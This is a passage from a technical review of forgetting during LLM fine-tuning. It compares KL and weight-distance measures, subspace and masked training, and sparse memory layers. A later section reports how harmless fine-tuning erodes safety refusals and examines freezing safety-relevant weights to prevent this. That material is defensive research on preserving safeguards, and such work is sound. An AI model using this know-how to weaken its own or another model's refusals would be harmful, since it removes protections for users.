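| Relative distance per matrix | $\frac1B\sum_k \lVert\delta^{(k)}\rVert/\lVert\theta_0^{(k)}\rVert$ | none |
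| Fisher-weighted distance | $\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2$ | old-task inputs |
| Forward KL divergence | average over $x$ of $\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$ | target-task inputs |
| Movement along leading singular directions | $1-\lVert Q_{\text{out}}\Delta W Q_{\text{in}}\rVert^2/\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$ | none |

The Fisher information $F_i$ measures each weight's importance, as in elastic weight consolidation. The matrices $Q_{\text{out}}$ and $Q_{\text{in}}$ are the projections from Subspace Tuning, so the last formula gives the share of the squared change that involves a leading direction.

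Reverse KL swaps $\pi_0$ and $\pi$. Suppose a model gives probability 0.2 to each of five correct answers, and after training it gives 0.96 to one and 0.01 to each of the others. The model is as accurate as before, but the forward KL is 2.08 and the reverse KL is 1.39. Forward KL is higher here because it puts more weight on answers that the starting model often gave and the new model rarely gives.

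### Why a short move can do more damage

If the starting model is at a minimum of the old task's loss, the slope there is zero, and a small change $\delta$ raises that loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures. Take two weights with $H = \operatorname{diag}(100, 1)$. Moving the first weight by 0.1 costs $\tfrac12\times100\times0.01 = 0.5$. Moving the second by 0.3 costs $\tfrac12\times0.09 = 0.045$, so a move three times as long does about an eleventh of the damage.

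A sparse change can also do more damage than a dense one. If 10,000 weights each have a curvature of 1 and each moves by 0.003, the total distance is again 0.3 and the loss again rises by 0.045. Changing the single sensitive weight by 0.1 still raises it by 0.5.

The MoFO theorem about distance avoids this problem by assuming that the pre-training loss is $\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Its curvature is the same in every direction, so the closer solution always has the lower pre-training loss. With unequal curvature, the closer solution can have the higher loss. Suppose the two weights in the theorem's fine-tuning loss have targets of 1 and 2. MoFO moves the first weight and ends at (1, 0). If the pre-training loss has curvature 100 in the first weight and 1 in the second, it is 50 at that solution but only 2 at the more distant solution (0, 2).

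The curvature estimate holds only for small weight changes, and a starting model is rarely at a minimum of the loss for every ability a user cares about. Away from a minimum, the slope of the loss also matters, and fine-tuning can even improve an old ability.

For small changes, KL has the same form, $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the full Fisher matrix for the inputs on which KL is measured. KL on old-task inputs therefore estimates damage to the old task, while KL on target-task inputs reflects only how much the target answers changed. For example, a weight change that ruined the model's French but didn't affect its target answers would have zero KL on the target task. Only experiments can therefore show whether KL on the target task predicts forgetting, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

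### Adam, Lion and MoFO

The main evidence for weight distance comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that Pythia-160M stayed closer to its starting weights and forgot less when trained with Adam than with Lion. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths questions with Adam, Lion and MoFO, for 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 epochs each. Models that had moved farther, measured by relative distance per matrix, had higher losses on RedPajama, a public dataset that stood in for Llama 2's undisclosed training text. They also scored lower on MMLU. Chen and colleagues describe both relationships as strong.

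Comparing twelve combinations of optimiser and training length can't isolate the effect of distance from the starting weights. Longer training increases this distance, but it also makes the model fit the target data more closely and changes its outputs more. Step length could also explain the differences between optimisers, as on Pythia-160M. A stronger test would compare models at the same distance from the starting weights but in different directions.

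### The 2024 scaling law

An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024), tried to predict forgetting from the size and length of the training run. Kalajdzievski trained Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA for 260 steps, at ranks from 8 to 256. One set of runs used instruction data, and another used 100 news articles from September 2023, after the model's release. The study measured forgetting by how poorly the tuned model predicted the starting model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text. This measures output drift on general text, so the study treats drift and forgetting as the same thing.

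Forgetting $\mathcal{L}_f$ rose in a nearly straight line as the fine-tuning loss $\mathcal{L}_{ft}$ fell:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = s - c\,\mathcal{L}_{ft}$$

The slope $c$ was 1.73 for the instruction data and 1.06 for the news, so lowering the fine-tuning loss by 0.1 raised forgetting by about 0.17 or 0.11. The line had an $R^2$ of 0.945 for the instruction data and 0.974 for the news, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains. A second formula used the number of trained parameters $P$ and the number of steps $N$:

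$$\mathcal{L}_f(P,N) = s' - c'\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

The other letters are positive constants fitted to each dataset. Training more parameters or taking more steps shrinks the bracketed term and increases forgetting. This formula fit slightly better, with $R^2$ values of 0.960 and 0.977.

Kalajdzievski concluded that, for a given fine-tuning loss, neither early stopping nor training fewer parameters avoids forgetting. But the law came from one method, LoRA, with one optimiser, so it doesn't rule out a better trade-off between fine-tuning loss and forgetting with another method. The straight line also tended to underestimate forgetting for other fine-tuning methods and very different numbers of parameters.

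The study gives a good reason to look beyond test scores. After 200 steps on instruction data, the model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but just 67.2% of its answers matched the starting model's. However, some of the changed answers must have been improvements, and measuring agreement with the starting model counts those as forgetting too.

### Forward KL on ParityMNIST

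Shenfeld and colleagues compared many measures of drift on a network small enough to retrain hundreds of times. They trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on digits and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. In the digit task, ParityMNIST, any digit with the same parity as the pictured one counts as correct. For a picture of a 4, the network can answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so many different output distributions solve the task perfectly.

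Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer. One version of SFT taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, while another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd digits. Shenfeld and colleagues tried 15 learning rates and tested checkpoints saved during training, which gave about 500 results per method. They fitted a quadratic curve relating each measure to forgetting.

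| Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of weight change (its largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Euclidean change in the network's internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in activations | 0.52 |
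| Sum of absolute weight changes (L1) | 0.34 |

Forgetting plotted against forward KL followed almost the same curve for reinforcement learning and both kinds of SFT. The sparsity of the weight change did not help predict forgetting, because it came from bfloat16 rounding. The comparison did not include plain Euclidean weight distance or movement along leading singular directions.

The low Fisher-weighted score is surprising, because this measure used old-task inputs and should approximate the curvature estimate. The score may be low because the measure describes sensitivity only near the starting weights, and many runs moved far from them. The 0.96 figure is somewhat uncertain, since checkpoints from the same run are not independent. This affects every measure in the table, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual values.

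Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea by changing the SFT labels. They drew labels from the distribution over correct digits closest to the starting model's, which keeps that model's relative probabilities among those digits. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. The answers a model learns therefore seem to matter more than the training algorithm. But labels closer to the model's existing answers probably also require smaller weight changes, so these tests don't separate the effect of KL from that of weight distance.

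### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues use the name RL's Razor for the principle that, among the solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning prefers those closest in KL to the starting model. Their argument begins with a model that samples answers from a distribution $p$ and keeps only the correct ones, the set $S$. The kept answers have the distribution $p(y)/p(S)$, where $p(S)$ is the total probability of a correct answer. For any other distribution $q$ over correct answers,

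$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ is the distribution of the kept answers. Sampling and filtering therefore gives the closest fully correct distribution. If the model starts out correct a quarter of the time, the smallest possible KL is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

Reinforcement learning repeats this process with the updated model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it converges to the closest correct solution if the distributions the model can represent form an exponential family. The distributions a neural network can represent generally do not. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while forward KL was a slightly better predictor of forgetting.

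### KL in language models

The relationship was weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. A quadratic function of forward KL predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71. They attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in its experiments, which covered two model families with one to eight billion weights and included safety tests among the old tasks.

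They agree that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions, SFT raised the target score by 11.1 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the target score by 14.6 with no loss elsewhere. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference, so the penalty doesn't explain the result.

One of their comparisons appears to conflict with RL's Razor. They also ran SFT on correct answers sampled from the starting model. By the formula above, these answers come from the fully correct distribution closest to that model, yet training on them still caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Sampling new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch greatly reduced the forgetting. Perhaps SFT on a fixed sample fits those answers too closely and moves the model well past the distribution they came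 from. If so, the KL of the training data poorly predicts the KL of the finished model.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught four models new facts from news-style passages and biomedical documents. Plain fine-tuning did the most damage to the abilities that had improved most in post-training, with a correlation of about 0.9. This suggests that fine-tuning moved the models back towards their pre-trained behaviour. KL measures the size of a change in outputs, so it can't distinguish such a reversal from other changes of the same size.

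If high KL causes forgetting, penalizing KL should reduce forgetting, but it did not do so reliably in these experiments. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that SFT with a KL penalty damaged instruction-following, maths and coding about as much as SFT without one. Chavan and colleagues tried three strengths of reverse-KL penalty on science data, and the general average fell from 78.0 to between 60.1 and 64.3. They report test scores but not the KL each run reached, so the penalties may have failed to keep KL low.

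### Subspace Tuning and the direction of movement

Subspace Tuning controls where the weights move. Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on four subjects, usually protecting 99% of the singular directions in each matrix. The table gives the target score, then the average on five general benchmarks. The starting model averaged 81.0 on those five.

| Subject | Starting target score | SFT | Subspace Tuning | Subspace Tuning, directions recomputed every 10 steps |
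|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2 | 77.6 / 55.5 | 80.1 / 80.0 | 84.0 / 80.2 |
| Finance | 70.5 | 72.3 / 23.7 | 73.0 / 82.3 | 75.3 / 75.7 |
| Pathology | 78.3 | 80.4 / 34.7 | 77.3 / 77.2 | 82.1 / 72.3 |
| Medicine | 74.8 | 72.9 / 36.3 | 72.4 / 78.9 | 76.6 / 71.2 |

Across the four subjects, SFT and Subspace Tuning with fixed directions had almost the same average target score, but SFT lost 43.4 points of general ability and Subspace Tuning lost 1.4. The strongest result was in science, where the model learned a lot and forgot little. In pathology and medicine, the fixed version retained general ability well but scored below the starting model on the target task. Recomputing the directions produced gains on the target task in both subjects but lowered general ability by 8.7 and 9.8 points.

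Subspace Tuning retained more general ability in larger models. After five epochs on science data, it lost 8.0 points at 1.7 billion weights, 3.6 at 4 billion, and 0.9 at both 8 and 14 billion. SFT lost between 30 and 38 points at every size. In a separate two-epoch experiment with 32 billion weights, Subspace Tuning lost 1.0 point and SFT lost 15.6. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that SFT's trade-off on science questions did not improve with model size, in tests of up to 14 billion weights.

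Subspace Tuning also reduced forward KL by a factor of two to four. Chavan and colleagues measured this on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, not on the target task. Restricting the weights therefore kept the model's general predictions closer to the original, but the result doesn't test the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed.

A projection that removes most directions also makes the steps much shorter, so these experiments don't separate the effect of direction from the effect of step length. In a test on finance data, protecting a larger share of directions steadily improved retention, but it also left less room for the weights to move. A useful control would protect the same number of randomly chosen directions and use steps of equal length.

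Results from a related method, OPLoRA, suggest that the strongest few directions don't account for all the forgetting, although OPLoRA differs from Subspace Tuning in other ways too. OPLoRA trains LoRA while fully protecting the strongest 16 to 128 directions of each matrix (128 is about 3% of the directions in a matrix with 4,096). Its general average across the four subjects was 63.1, compared with 37.6 for SFT, but this was still 17.9 points below the starting model. Protecting 99% of the directions raised the average to about 73.

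SFT and Subspace Tuning both used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, which may also exaggerate how much general ability SFT loses. In a test of three learning rates and two schedules on finance data, Subspace Tuning retained more general ability than SFT, but SFT achieved its best target scores at the lowest rate, $10^{-5}$.

Subspace Tuning's advantage was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on tool use, the model lost 11.3 points of general ability under SFT and 5.6 under Subspace Tuning. After training on science questions, it lost 5.5 points under SFT and 5.7 under Subspace Tuning. For the science task, Chavan and colleagues had reduced the protected share to 90% so that the model could learn it. Some individual scores also fell further under Subspace Tuning. After tool-use training, the score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, fell from 80.5 to 65.5 under Subspace Tuning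 and to 74.3 under SFT.

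## Training one fixed part of the model

Subspace Tuning usually fixes its protected directions before training starts. Other methods similarly choose a set of weights once, train only those, and freeze the rest for the whole run.

### What a fixed mask guarantees

With a fixed mask, frozen weights keep their starting values, provided that weight decay isn't applied to them. If the mask selects 10% of the weights, at least 90% of the model's weights stay unchanged, however long training lasts. A moving mask can change more weights in total than it selects at each step. MoFO updated 3% of Pythia-160M's weights at a time, but about 30% had changed noticeably after 200 steps. Like LoRA, a fixed mask can also save optimiser memory.

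Training only one fixed part of the model limits which solutions it can reach. For example, with the loss $(\theta_1-1)^2+(\theta_2-1)^2$ and a start at (0, 0), alternating between the two weights brings the loss to zero, while freezing $\theta_2$ keeps it at 1 or above no matter how long training runs. Large networks have so many solutions that training a small part is often enough, but if that part is chosen poorly, the choice can't be corrected later in the run.

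Frozen weights also don't guarantee unchanged behaviour. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with both weights starting at 1. If training moves $a$ to 0 while $b$ stays frozen, the network outputs zero for every input. A frozen layer still computes the same function, but its inputs may change if earlier layers are trained.

### Choosing attention heads by a short trial run

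One way to choose is by component. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Data*, train about 10% of a model's attention heads and freeze everything else, including all the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Their method, P2D, chooses the heads as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 20 steps on 100 random examples of the target task.
2. For each head $h$, multiply its query, key and value matrices together, and turn the entries of the product into a probability distribution: $P_h = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_q W_k^\top W_v/\tau\big)$, where $\tau$ controls how evenly the probability spreads.
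3. Score the head by the Wasserstein distance between its distributions in the starting model and in the copy. This distance measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
4. Train the 10% of heads with the highest scores.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues define the important heads as those whose removal would hurt the target task most. But they score each head by how much its weights shift in a brief trial, which may not identify the same heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, they picked 79 of the 784 heads in each trial. The choice was at least stable, since trials on different samples shared 91% of their picks on average, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

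The choice of heads also affected how much the models learned. Across three models and three tasks (maths, dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions), the starting models scored 31.9 on average. Full fine-tuning raised this to 54.7, training the chosen heads to 56.2, and training the same number of random heads to 46.6. Training random heads achieved about 65% of the gain from full fine-tuning, much like random selection in the MoFO experiments.

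P2D also uses the chosen heads to pick 10% of the training data. The paper's headline gain of 8.3 points is the whole pipeline's lead over full fine-tuning on data picked by another selection method. The pipeline scored 2.8 points lower than full fine-tuning on all the data, but took about a third of the time.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting by training Qwen2.5-7B on general chat data and testing it on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

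| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.2 | 88.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.3 | 61.9 |
| LoRA | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| Chosen heads | 67.5 | 78.2 |

Training only the heads reduced forgetting, but the model still lost 6.8 and 9.9 points with well over 90% of its weights unchanged. The comparison doesn't include training randomly chosen heads or measure how well each model learned to chat, so it can't show whether these heads are safer to train than others, or whether the model forgot less because it learned less.

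### Freezing the weights that matter to old abilities

P2D finds the weights needed for the new task. *Model-Dowser* (Hwang, Nguyen and Kim, 2026) instead finds the weights that the model's existing outputs depend on and freezes them. The paper tests this method on models that answer questions about images.

The score comes from tracing one weight's effect on the output. Weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies an input $h_j$ and adds the result to unit $i$ of its layer, so changing the weight by $\Delta W_{ij}$ changes that unit by $\Delta W_{ij}h_j$. If $J_i$ lists how fast each of the model's outputs changes with unit $i$, the outputs shift by about $\lVert J_i\rVert\,|\Delta W_{ij}|\,|h_j|$. Nobody knows $\Delta W_{ij}$ before training, so Model-Dowser substitutes the weight's current size:

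$$S_{ij} = \lVert J_i\rVert\,|W_{ij}|\,|h_j|$$

This score estimates how far the outputs would shift if the weight became zero. It is a doubtful substitute for the shift caused by training the weight if the optimiser is Adam, which moves large and small weights by similar amounts. Suppose two weights, of sizes 0.5 and 0.01, both have $\lVert J_i\rVert = 3$ and $h_j = 2$. Their scores are 3 and 0.06, so the method is far more likely to freeze the larger one. Yet moving either weight by 0.001 shifts the outputs by the same 0.006.

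Model-Dowser needs no old training data, because the model generates 64 prompts from random starting tokens. Computing $J_i$ in full would take a backward pass for every output, so the method adds up the outputs with random signs and runs one backward pass through the sum. If a unit affects two outputs at rates of 3 and 4, the signed sum changes at a rate of ±7 or ±1. The average square is 25, which equals $3^2+4^2$. The ranking from eight sets of signs per prompt had a correlation of 0.89 with one based on real questions.

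Before training, the method ranks the weights within each layer and makes the lowest-scoring share, usually 10%, trainable. Hwang and colleagues compared this with a random mask by fine-tuning NVILA-Lite-2B to classify images. The table shows the average score on six older benchmarks, on which the model averaged 62.3 before fine-tuning.

| Share of weights trainable | Random mask | Model-Dowser |
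|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| 25% | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| 50% | 39.2 | 47.5 |
| 75% | 25.6 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 20.4 | 24.9 |
| 100% (full fine-tuning) | 13.8 | 13.8 |

Accuracy on the new task was between 90.5% and 92.6% in every row. With 10% of the weights trainable, the random mask prevented 84% of the loss from full fine-tuning and Model-Dowser prevented 88%. At that level, the number of trainable weights mattered far more than which weights they were. The score helped more when half or three quarters of the weights could change, saving eight to ten points.

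The experiments used the same learning rate throughout, so a smaller mask also made each update smaller. Full fine-tuning may have used too high a rate or trained for too long. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was fine-tuned on image captioning, full fine-tuning scored 100.0 on that task, while training 10% of the weights scored 123.6.

Some of the measured forgetting was probably also a change in answer format. After full fine-tuning on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams, NVILA scored between 0.0 and 1.1 on four benchmarks that ask for short written answers. But it scored 78.0 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMBench, almost the same as before. Model-Dowser kept the four written-answer scores close to their starting values, so freezing weights also preserved the model's answer format.

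### When the two aims conflict

A weight can matter a great deal to the new task and to the old ones. P2D would train such a weight and Model-Dowser would freeze it. A version of the earlier one-equation problem shows what is at stake. Suppose training must raise one output by 1 by moving a single weight, whose effect on that output is $a$ and whose curvature in the old task's loss is $h$. The weight has to move by $1/a$, which raises the old loss by

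$$\frac{h}{2a^2}$$

| Weight | Effect on new task, $a$ | Old-task curvature, $h$ | Required move | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |

Choosing the weight that most affects the new task gives A, and choosing the one that least affects the old task gives C. Training either one does ten times as much damage as training B. A good rule has to compare a weight's effects on the two tasks, because a weight that hardly affects the old task may also hardly affect the new one and so need a very large change.

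The two approaches can pick the same weights if the new task relies on weights that the old tasks barely use, but they conflict if the old and new tasks rely on the same weights. Real models contain both shared and task-specific weights. In P2D's maps of Qwen2.5-7B, some attention heads scored highly on several tasks and others on only one. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found heavy overlap between the neurons (single units within a layer) responsible for safe answers and those responsible for helpful ones.

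### Training memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning uses a score that takes both sides into account. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for models with a memory layer, a large table that replaces one feed-forward layer. Each row, or slot, holds a key and a value, both lists of numbers. For each token, the layer compares a query with the keys, finds the best matches, and outputs a weighted average of their values. The model in the experiments had 1.3 billion weights before the feed-forward layer was replaced. Its table had a million slots, and the layer read up to 128 of them for each token.

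The rest of the model stays frozen, and each batch trains only the values of a few slots. The fixed mask therefore covers everything outside the table, while a moving mask operates inside it. To choose slots, Lin and colleagues borrow TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere. The score of slot $i$ is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n(i)+1}$$

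where $c(i)$ counts how often the current batch reads the slot and $n(i)$ is the number of background batches, out of $N$, that read it at least once. The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary web text. Suppose a slot receives 1% of a batch's reads. If all 1,000 background batches also read it, its score is zero. If only nine did, its score is about 0.046, and training is much more likely to update it.

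In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with each batch containing 64 paraphrases of a single fact. With sparse memory, each step trained 500 memory slots, or about half a million parameters out of a billion. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

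Further tests support the slot-selection rule. Training every slot that a batch read gave similar learning but more forgetting. Choosing 500 slots by read count alone did the same, and the difference from the rule grew when only 50 slots could change. Full fine-tuning of the same memory model caused much worse forgetting, so the memory layer alone doesn't explain the result.

Lin and colleagues used AdamW for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and plain SGD for sparse memory. They had first used AdamW for every method. Sparse memory already caused less forgetting then, and switching it to SGD reduced forgetting further. This is consistent with AdamW's tendency to keep changing weights whose gradients are masked. With SGD, full fine-tuning scored at most 0.65 on the new facts, while sparse memory scored above 0.7.

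Most existing models have no memory layer, so two projects in 2026 tried adding one. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, removed three feed-forward layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B and put untrained memory layers in their place. This damaged the model immediately, and they had to train the new layers on general instructions before teaching it anything else. They also tried a different slot score:

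$$p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the slot's share of reads in the current batch and $q(i)$ is its share in the background. Summed over all slots, this is the KL divergence between the two read distributions. Neither score was consistently better, since the model retained more with TF-IDF when learning from one set of trivia questions and more with the KL score when learning from another.

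In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, the same four researchers (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether to keep the original layers when adding memory. They trained the same model on 60,000 four-choice medical exam questions, either replacing three feed-forward layers with memory or keeping those layers and adding the memory's output, scaled down to 1% at first. In the table, perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on trivia questions measure forgetting.

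| Method | Medical accuracy | Perplexity (lower is better) | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces layers, KL score | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory added, KL score | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory added, TF-IDF score | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Replacing the layers caused a lot of damage and produced almost no learning. Adding memory avoided the damage, but the model made less than half the gain of full fine-tuning with the KL score and hardly any with TF-IDF. These results are much weaker than the original ones, where the model learned as much with sparse memory as with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning might also have caused little forgetting if training had stopped after a gain of 2.5 points.

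The retrofit may have learned less because its memory was new and small. It had 16,384 slots in each of three layers, instead of a million slots that had been part of the model since pre-training. Gupta and colleagues also masked the gradient while using AdamW, a combination Lin and colleagues had abandoned.

Adding the three memory layers also makes the model permanently 10.5% larger, since they contain about 52 million weights. Before learning the target task, the new layers need two passes through 50,000 chat responses. Each later step changes at most 1.38 million weights, but that count leaves out the training needed to prepare the table.

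### Where refusals depend on the weights

Models can quickly lose their existing ability to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, and most fine-tuning data don't cover it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless instruction examples in only 25 steps. The share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and the MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0. With LoRA, the share of unsafe answers was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000, even though LoRA freezes all the original weights.

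If a small part of the model controlled refusals, freezing it would be an obvious defence. Several studies have found such parts, but in different places. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a run of adjacent layers in the middle of the model that separate malicious requests from normal ones. This finding led to SPPFT, a method that protects those layers during fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports that safety neurons are mostly in the first several layers and make up less than 1% of all weights. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* puts the share of safety neurons at about 5%. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) points to feed-forward layers and to blocks in the middle of the network.

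Guo and colleagues, by contrast, traced the damage from fine-tuning to the final layers. In the last layer, one feed-forward matrix became 11.2 times as sensitive for refusals but only 1.2 times as sensitive for science questions. Copying the last layer's output from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but this is weaker evidence. The model computes its next word directly from that output, so copying it should restore the preference wherever the damage began.

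These findings may describe different stages of the same process, in which earlier layers detect a harmful request and later ones produce the refusal. Guo and colleagues found that the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying had become stronger. If this account is right, freezing the layers that detect harm would leave the more vulnerable later layers free to change.

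### Freezing safety weights during harmless fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues report that SN-Tune strengthens refusals by training only the safety neurons and freezing the rest of the model. Their other method, RSN-Tune, separates safety neurons from the foundation neurons that support general abilities, so that later fine-tuning doesn't disrupt the model's safety. *NeST* (2026) uses a design similar to SN-Tune's, in which neurons that resemble each other share one update.

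In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) found that freezing weights only partly preserved a model's safety training. They took a version of Llama-2-7B trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on a harmless task. With no weights frozen, the fine-tuned model answered 53.8% of harmful prompts, averaged over four sets. Freezing the 10% of weights most relevant to safety reduced this to 34.0%, freezing 30% to 21.4%, and freezing 50% to 18.4%.

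Their explanation is that safety depends on combinations of weights. Suppose a unit computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and harmful requests always produce inputs with $x_1=x_2$. The unit's response to them then depends only on $w_1+w_2$. Freezing $w_1$ doesn't protect that sum, because $w_2$ can still change. Training can instead treat the sum and the difference of the two weights as the parameters. Freezing the sum then protects the response completely and leaves the difference free to change for the new task.

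Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for whole matrices. It records a layer's inputs while the model processes harmful prompts paired with refusals, and finds the main directions $U$ of those inputs. It then rewrites the weight matrix as $\widetilde W = WU$, freezes the entries of $\widetilde W$ with the largest gradients on the refusal data (usually 10%), and trains the rest. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on school word problems.

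| Method | Harmful prompts answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2 |
| Freezing important weights | 9.2% | 40.4 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0 |
| SN-Tune | 27.2% | 39.0 |
| RSN-Tune | 20.7% | 40.3 |

On this model, ordinary freezing achieved most of the improvement. Changing the coordinates improved safety by a further 2.3 points but lowered the maths score by 1.4 points. The new coordinates helped much more in the Llama-2-7B test described above, where WSR-Tune with 10% frozen reduced the share to 14.7%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing 1% of the entries worked as well as freezing 10% (6.8% compared with 6.9%). The main ablation doesn't include a run with new coordinates and nothing frozen, so it doesn't show how much the freezing itself contributes.

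Kim and colleagues' results for neuron freezing contradict those of Zhao and colleagues. The gap was even larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered 54.4% of harmful prompts after SN-Tune and 55.3% after RSN-Tune, compared with 9.3% after full fine-tuning. Protecting some neurons should not make refusals so much worse than protecting none. Kim and colleagues chose a learning rate separately for each method, so differences in training may explain part of the result. An independent comparison at matched learning rates would be more convincing than either paper's results for its own method.

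Other evidence suggests that no choice of coordinates will separate safety cleanly. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models. They found the main directions of the weight changes produced by safety training, then fine-tuned the models on maths data mixed with harmful examples. Removing those directions from the new weight changes reduced harmful answers, but no faster than removing random directions did, and it hurt maths performance more. The directions seemed to matter for learning in general. This experiment tested filtering out harmful learning rather than preserving refusals during harmless training, and WSR-Tune finds its directions from a layer's inputs rather than from weight changes. Still, if safety and useful skills share directions, freezing enough of them to protect safety will also restrict those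 skills. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) makes the same criticism of freezing, and instead removes training examples that are likely to weaken refusals.

Repairing the model after fine-tuning avoids restricting what it can learn. *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection* (2025) projects the weights of safety neurons onto safety directions, and *SLDR* (2026) adds a recovery module to a few selected layers and applies it only when needed. A short round of further training may be enough. Guo and colleagues found that training on 10 refusal examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. On Llama-3.1-8B, this repair usually changed general test scores by less than four points, although one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test.

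## Target-task gains against forgetting in direct comparisons

The two papers that tested SN-Tune reached opposite conclusions, possibly because they trained at different learning rates. The choice of learning rate can distort any comparison of fine-tuning methods. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) retested nine LoRA variants that earlier studies had presented as substantial improvements. The variants worked best at different learning rates, and when each method was trained at a well-chosen rate, all nine and plain LoRA reached peak scores within 1% to 2% of one another.

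A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate for every method. It also requires comparing methods at equal target scores or across whole Pareto fronts, since a method can forget less by learning less. Repeated runs with different random seeds show which differences are larger than chance variation. In the sparse-memory experiments of Gupta and colleagues, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 0.8 points on medical questions, but LoRA's score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Tests of old abilities also need to be broad, because fine-tuning can ruin one skill and spare another.

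In the MoFO experiments, Chen and colleagues plot Pareto fronts and test several kinds of ability, but they use only one learning rate per method in each experiment and report no repeated runs.

### MoFO on maths and medical data

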